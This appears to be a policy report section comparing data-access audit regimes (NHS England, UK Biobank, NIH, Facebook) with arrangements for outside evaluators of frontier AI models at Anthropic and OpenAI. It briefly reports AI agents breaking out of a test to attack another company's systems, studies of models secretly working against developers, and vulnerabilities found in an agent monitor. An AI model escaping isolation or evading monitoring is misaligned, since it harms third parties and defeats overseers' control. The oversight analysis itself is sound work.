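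The login rules in Daybreak and Fairwind would not have prevented either incident. A hardware key establishes who started a test but does not limit what the model can connect to during it. An outside evaluator that gives a model hacking tools on a badly isolated computer could cause the same kind of break-in, even if it had vetted all its staff and kept every password safe.

A contract for this kind of testing should therefore require a security check of the recipient's test environment before access begins. Someone other than the recipient could try to reach the internet from inside the environment and confirm that staff can stop a test at once. Reviewing documents would be a poor substitute, since Anthropic's environments were also supposed to be sealed. The check would need to be repeated whenever the recipient changed its network.

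OpenAI's addendum makes the customer responsible for everything done with its logins. If a model broke out of a customer's test and damaged another company's systems, OpenAI could argue that the customer had to pay, without the usual cap on liability. This gives customers a strong reason to isolate their tests, but a small non-profit might reasonably refuse to risk bankruptcy over the behaviour of a model that OpenAI built.

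### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as model evaluations that tested the company's safety claims. An embedded evaluator can also observe training and question staff, so may be able to learn why a model misbehaved.

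Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which would rule out Accenture.

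Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, goes further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it does not reveal what they hide.

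Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear is understandable, since a detail of how a company trained its model may be valuable to a rival. But the same detail may also be the best evidence that the model is unsafe. Letting METR object publicly is a good compromise because readers at least learn that the two sides disagree, though they still can't judge whether the missing passage matters.

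Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR's terms are the most generous. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Starting evaluators in the lowest tier lets Anthropic learn whether they can keep secrets, but it also gives them a reason to avoid offending the company during their first review.

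On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two other sections of the August risk report, one on models that act against their developers' intentions and one on automated research. The first review appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so METR had presumably begun it under earlier terms.

### What OpenAI agreed to

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The published facts are not enough to determine who was right, but staff who saw the dismissals may well have become more careful about what they told evaluators.

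On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey METR proposed.

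The table sets the terms for OpenAI's other assessors beside those of Anthropic's two non-profit evaluators.

| Evaluator and company | Work | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Its findings, with redactions it can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
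| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

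OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from unverified rumours. However, if an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and no document confirms it, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined, and how this limited its conclusions.

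Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The assessors work on short pilots, cannot read the company's Slack messages and may talk only to certain people. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

NHS England limits applicants for patient data to what their task requires, which protects patients. OpenAI could cite this practice to justify limiting evaluators in the same way, but the comparison is weak because limiting an evaluation can protect the company from criticism. OpenAI also did not publicly promise minimum access. Still, its terms are not stricter in every respect, since its assessors may see source code, while even METR's staff at Anthropic can't see the model's architecture.

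An earlier exercise suggests that short projects can be worthwhile. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported on 22 October. Letting outsiders attack such a system may help even a company that employs the people who built it.

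### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

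The auditor's task is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. PwC had much the same task at Facebook. An AI company with weak controls could likewise pass if the controls worked as designed.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Each company's auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish the results. Facebook's 2019 settlement gave the regulator more say over the assessor than the accord does.

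Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from a rule requiring accreditation. But the US defence department required government staff to check its private assessors before they could certify anyone, and the accord has no similar step.

The government later added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies agree on the minimum standards.

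OpenAI has presented its November agreements as a way of meeting the accord. The accord's wording allows this, because a company may use an "evaluator" instead of an auditor. But under the accord, the assessment should cover whether a company's controls work, and OpenAI's four assessors have mostly agreed to examine its models and tests. Apollo will cover part of the gap by studying whether OpenAI could detect a model working against it. METR may cover more in a second assessment that would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI had not settled the scope of that assessment when OpenAI announced the agreements.

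## Where audits fail and what carries over from data to models

The table compares the eight regimes described so far, including how the best-known breach in each came to light.

| Regime | Check before access | Purpose limit | Who audits | Power to end access | How the main breach came to light | Sanction used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England | Staff review the project and security documents | Approved project | NHS England, for a small share of agreements | Can end one agreement or all of them | Its own audits | Mostly corrective action plans |
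| UK Biobank | Background checks on institutions and researchers | Approved health research | NHS England audits UK Biobank, which may audit recipients' deletion | Can close accounts and ban institutions | Anonymous email | Bans on hospitals; platform closed to everyone |
| NIH | Committee review; self-attested security since 2025 | Described project | Nobody routinely | Can stop a project and bar a researcher | Published paper, then complaints | Three-year ban |
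| US defence research | Mostly self-assessment | None in the security standard | Mostly the contractor itself | Can refuse a contract | Unclear | $13 million settlement |
| Facebook before 2018 | Developers accept the terms | Improving the app | PwC assessed Facebook; apparently nobody inspected developers | Can remove an app | Press report | App removed; deletion certificates |
| EU access to non-public platform data | Regulator reviews documents | Research on systemic risks | No routine audit | Regulator, after hearing the researcher | No known breach, and no data released by mid-September 2026 | None |
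| Open model weights | None for most downloads | List of banned uses | Nobody | Licence ends but copies remain | Military-linked team published a paper | None reported |
| Restricted frontier models in 2026 | Identity and business checks | Mostly defensive security work | Developer monitors use | Developer, at once | News report | None reported |

Audits exposed the main breaches only at NHS England. This comparison slightly understates the value of audits, because NIH and Meta did not routinely audit recipients, and a fault that an auditor catches early rarely becomes a scandal. But auditors also reached favourable conclusions about UK Biobank and Facebook.

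### What the files leave out

Auditors mostly read documents, which rarely record misuse. NHS England found UK Biobank's file on a Chinese recipient in order because it held the signed contract, the approval and the risk assessment, but those documents would be the same if a researcher later sold the data.

A vague purpose makes the documents even less useful. UK Biobank at first gave researchers specific data to test a stated hypothesis. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, it began to supply broader datasets for exploratory work. This suits genetics, where researchers often look for links that nobody has predicted. But when a project starts without a specific question, an auditor has little basis for objecting that it has drifted.

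Lists of named users have a similar weakness. At the Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate reportedly used a colleague's login, so the platform's records would have shown a registered researcher at work. An auditor who compared the accounts with the approved list would have found no discrepancy. Checks on how accounts are used are more likely to catch this, for example by flagging one that suddenly exports far more than before. Data holders can also approve new team members quickly, so that researchers are less tempted to lend passwords to colleagues awaiting registration.

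Deletion is harder still to verify, because the recipient has to prove that something doesn't exist. Cambridge Analytica's staff missed copies even after searching their servers. NHS England's framework contract requires an auditable record of destruction, but such a record can't list a copy the recipient has forgotten.

Outsiders may also read more into an audit report than the auditor intended. NHS England states in its UK Biobank report that it wrote the document for its own purposes and accepts no liability to anyone who relies on it. A participant who saw "Low" risk in July 2025 could easily have taken it as a judgement on the safety of the whole database.

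### What a sample of 25 can find

Suppose that 3,000 projects hold sensitive data, about the number of UK Biobank projects with downloaded data in mid-2024. Suppose also that five of them, an invented figure, are in serious breach. An auditor chooses 25 projects at random, the same number that NHS England sampled.

Each serious breach has a 25 in 3,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all five is about (1 − 25/3,000)⁵, or 96%, which leaves a 4% chance that it includes at least one. If an auditor can recognize only one in ten serious breaches from the files, the chance of finding any falls to about 0.4%.

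A moderately larger sample would not help much. The auditor would need about 390 projects for a 50% chance of including at least one of the five, and about 1,100 for a 90% chance. A clean result from 25 projects is also weak evidence about the rest. If 150 of the 3,000 were in serious breach, the sample would miss all of them more than a quarter of the time.

Small samples are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. Six of the 25 recipients that NHS England sampled had not completed their latest annual report. If the same share held across 3,000 projects, about 720 reports would be missing. This estimate is rough, because NHS England made sure that its sample covered certain groups, and with only 25 cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to nearly a half. But the sample was enough to show a substantial gap in UK Biobank's main way of supervising recipients.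 Under UK Biobank's procedures, an institution that fails to meet its reporting duties loses access. NHS England did not say whether UK Biobank had suspended any of the six.

Auditors are more likely to find a serious breach if they choose projects that look suspicious. Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 projects have unusual downloads, late reports or unregistered co-authors, and that these include four of the five serious breaches. A random sample of 25 from the 300 would have about a 30% chance of including at least one. This supports the Oversight Committee's plan to choose deletion audits by risk. However, the method can miss breaches that show no warning signs, and a careful seller could file every report on time.

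### When the audited organisation pays the auditor

PwC, the private assessors in the US defence scheme and Accenture at Anthropic all had a financial reason to keep their clients happy. These cases don't show how much that influenced their findings, because nobody can compare the findings with an independent auditor's. An experiment on industrial pollution allows that comparison.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and send a report to the regulator. A factory could not use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But audits often sold for less than the measurements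 cost to take, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half in each:

- The factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency repeated some of the measurements without warning. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a second check.
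- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Factories also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. Incentives therefore explain the result better than the auditors' individual honesty does. This is a reason to doubt that a code of ethics or a declaration of interests would be enough to protect an AI company's evaluators from pressure.

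Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they can't tell which had the most effect. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. Pollution is unusually easy to check, because a second instrument can measure the same chimney. No instrument can measure whether Facebook's privacy controls are adequate, and two honest assessors might disagree. The experiment is less relevant to NHS England, because the recipients of its data neither choose nor pay the auditors.

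A data holder could still copy the second check by having another team repeat one audit in five. It could also stage a breach, much like a theoretical scheme Duflo and colleagues mention, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In 2024, UK Biobank could have asked a trusted researcher to export a file of invented participants from its platform. If nobody had noticed, UK Biobank would have learned about the weakness in its monitoring without risking real data.

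### When a breach pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offence as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits it if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. For someone who cares only about the average result, a breach of a data contract pays when:

gain > chance of audit × chance that the audit detects the breach × cost of the sanction

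Suppose a laboratory could save £10,000 of staff time by giving data to an outside collaborator without approval. The table shows the breach's expected cost to the laboratory under four arrangements. All the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance of audit | Chance of detection | Cost of sanction | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare audit, then an action plan | 1% | 20% | £5,000 | £10 |
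| Rare audit, then loss of access | 1% | 20% | £500,000 | £1,000 |
| Rare audit, with a much harsher penalty | 1% | 20% | £2 million | £4,000 |
| Automatic checks on every project, then loss of access | 100% | 20% | £500,000 | £100,000 |

Only the automatic checks make the expected penalty for the breach larger than the gain. With rare audits, the sanction would have to exceed £5 million to outweigh a gain of £10,000. Few laboratories could pay that, and a data holder would hesitate to demand it over one shared file.

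In this formula, doubling the chance of an audit has the same effect as doubling the sanction. But Becker reports a common view among people with experience of the courts that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. This seems plausible for data contracts, because a data holder can easily write in a harsher penalty, but recipients may doubt that the holder would ever enforce it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages, which give officials more to lose if they are caught, reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

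The formula also leaves out tips. If the laboratory thought there was a 3% chance of losing access because a colleague reported it, the expected cost would rise by £15,000, which is more than the laboratory would gain. An easy, anonymous way to report misuse would be cheap and might therefore deter more breaches than a few extra audits. The tip that exposed the UK Biobank listings came from someone who asked for anonymity.

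The model assumes that offenders weigh gains against losses, which fits some of them badly. If the hospitals' accounts are right, a postgraduate and a temporary employee took UK Biobank's data, but the hospitals were the ones banned. The sellers may have had little to lose, so the threat of a ban could have stopped them only by making the hospitals supervise them better. Careless researchers who upload a data folder with their code don't weigh gains against losses. Automatic checks on uploads would prevent more of these mistakes than a larger penalty would.

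### Why data holders hesitate to punish

NHS England can terminate an agreement, but its published audits almost always lead to an action plan, partly because ending access would also end useful research. The stakes are even higher at UK Biobank. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a BMJ Group article, reports that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used its data and contributed to over 18,000 papers. When UK Biobank closed its platform, it stopped the work of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

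Smaller sanctions are easier to use, so recipients have more reason to expect them. A data holder can suspend one user, withhold new data or refuse the institution's next application. UK Biobank took a similar approach by making renewed access depend on training, annual reports and deletion. Caixin reports that UK Biobank also plans to review the identity and qualifications of researchers and institutions, check how well they manage data, monitor breaches more actively and strengthen its penalties.

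Punishment is even harder when the recipient is abroad. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* notes that intelligence officials had raised concerns in 2025 because one in five successful applications came from China. After the listings appeared, UK Biobank hired a Chinese law firm to send takedown notices and asked the British government to help it reach Alibaba. It could ban a hospital in Changsha, but it had no practical way to search the hospital's computers.

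Governments sometimes respond by excluding whole countries, as NIH has done. UK Biobank was less strict with Russia. According to NHS England, it stopped approving new projects there after government guidance in 2022 but let existing ones finish. This spared researchers who had already begun, but it left data in a country where UK Biobank would struggle to enforce its contract. Keeping data on a platform avoids some of this difficulty, because the data holder can close an account without going through a foreign court.

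### What audits still do well

Most of the faults that the published audits found were careless, and auditors are good at correcting those. At Bristol, auditors found that people who didn't need patient records could open the folder containing them, and the hospital trust restricted access. Without the audit, someone might later have abused that access. The public doesn't hear about abuses that audits prevent, so a list of scandals understates the value of audits.

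The records that recipients keep for auditors are also useful later as evidence. With a signed project description, NIH could show that Bryan Pesta had gone beyond his second request. A false security score can support a claim under the US False Claims Act. Without such documents, a recipient could more easily say it had misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

Audits are also much cheaper than locked research environments. NHS Digital's contract for outside help with audits in 2022 was worth at most £450,000. Spread over 30 audits, that would be £15,000 each, excluding its own staff costs. UK Biobank received £20 million from Wellcome to set up its platform. Hiring the 80 people it thought it needed to check files by hand would have cost £4 million a year, at £50,000 each. The comparison exaggerates the extra cost of security, because UK Biobank needed a platform anyway for its genome data.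 But a small charity with one sensitive dataset may be able to afford only an occasional audit.

Locked environments also create problfor researchers. They may lack the tools they need, and they have to stop work if the platform closes, whereas a laboratory with its own copy can carry on.

Even so, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the end of downloads the most important of UK Biobank's reforms, because the old arrangement depended on trust. Ending downloads is right for data whose loss would be serious and permanent. Audits make more sense as the main safeguard for less sensitive data. On a platform, they can also check what the software can't, such as whether a project has kept to its purpose.

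### How models resemble data

Using an AI model remotely is much like working in a secure research environment, and holding a copy of its weights is much like holding downloaded data. Remote use largely removes the sampling problem, because the developer's software can examine every request instead of 25 files. But checking every request can produce many false alarms. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which ten are seriously harmful. A filter that catches nine of the ten but flags one honest request in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Staff would have to read more than 100 alerts for each harmful request caught, and many of the false alarms would come from safety researchers, whose work often looks like misuse.

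Checking outputs is also harder for models than for data. UK Biobank can give researchers simple rules for publishing results, such as suppressing or rounding very small numbers and including at least 100 participants in each cell of an online results browser. No numerical threshold separates a model's safe answers about a software flaw from dangerous ones. Researchers can also wait a day for someone to approve a table, but they can't hold a useful conversation with a model if a person has to approve each reply.

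If a developer trained the model on participants' records, the contract also has to protect the participants, because UK Biobank's Oversight Committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could extract those records from the model.

### Two ways in which models differ

Hospital records cause harm when someone discloses or misuses them. An AI model can also cause harm through its own actions, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A recipient of a model could therefore keep passwords safe, stay within the approved purpose and still cause a serious incident.

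Data access contracts contain little about this. A contract for testing a capable model needs to specify which networks and tools the model may reach, who monitors it and how they can stop it. It also needs a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. London's secure data environment gives recipients 48 hours, which is reasonable for a misplaced file, but an escaped agent could attack many systems in that time.

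The possible scale of the harm also weakens deterrence. If a misused model caused £100 million of damage and the developer had a one in ten chance of catching the person responsible, the penalty would have to be £1 billion for offenders to bear the full cost on average. Almost no recipient could pay that, so for the most dangerous models, checks before access matter far more than any penalty afterwards.

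The other difference is that researchers can't delete what they remember, which is a bigger problem with models than with data. Someone who discovers a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can destroy the transcript and still remember the prompt, which may be their main finding. A researcher working with health data might likewise remember a neighbour's diagnosis, but most people who analyse 500,000 records remember only overall patterns, which they were always meant to publish.

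A temporary duty of confidentiality, as in the safe harbour proposals, is more useful here than a deletion certificate. Once the developer has fixed the model on its own servers, a prompt the researcher remembers is no longer much use. But if the weights are already public, the flaw remains in every old copy. Fixing the model also doesn't help if the researcher has learned how to make a weapon, because they no longer need the model.

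### Which clauses keep their force

The table shows how the main clauses of a data access contract apply to models. It separates weights that a developer gives to a known laboratory under contract from weights that anyone can download.

| Clause | Remote use | Weights held by a known recipient | Weights anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Strong, unless users lend their logins | Strong, and the last chance to refuse | None |
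| Purpose limit | Moderate: logs show requests but not always intentions | Weak: depends on the recipient's records | Weak: mainly restrains established companies |
| Security conditions | Strong if someone tests them, including the isolation of the model's tools | Essential, because a thief would have a permanent copy | None |
| Ban on passing access on | Moderate: developer may spot a shared account | Binds the recipient but not whoever gets a leaked copy | Licences usually allow sharing |
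| Audit right | Strong: developer can compare its logs with the recipient's records | Moderate: auditors can inspect the sites they know about | Almost none |
| Incident reporting | Strong: developer can act on a report at once | Useful as a warning, but cannot bring a copy back | Depends on volunteers |
| Termination | Strong once the developer detects a problem | A legal duty that the developer cannot enforce by technical means | Mostly symbolic |
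| Deletion certificate | Minor: covers transcripts and results | Weak: cannot rule out another copy | None |

The termination clause changes most between settings. When researchers use a model remotely, the clause may be the developer's best protection, though researchers who criticize the developer need a fast way to appeal a termination. Once a recipient has a copy of the weights, the clause gives the developer little more than grounds to sue.

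Security conditions change in the opposite way. A developer can tolerate some weakness in a remote user's security if it can detect odd behaviour and close the account. It can't take back weights after transferring them, so a recipient's own statement that its security is adequate is a poor basis for the transfer. An independent inspection beforehand would be worth the expense, even if it delayed the research. Where the research allows, researchers could avoid the transfer by working on the developer's premises or through an interface.
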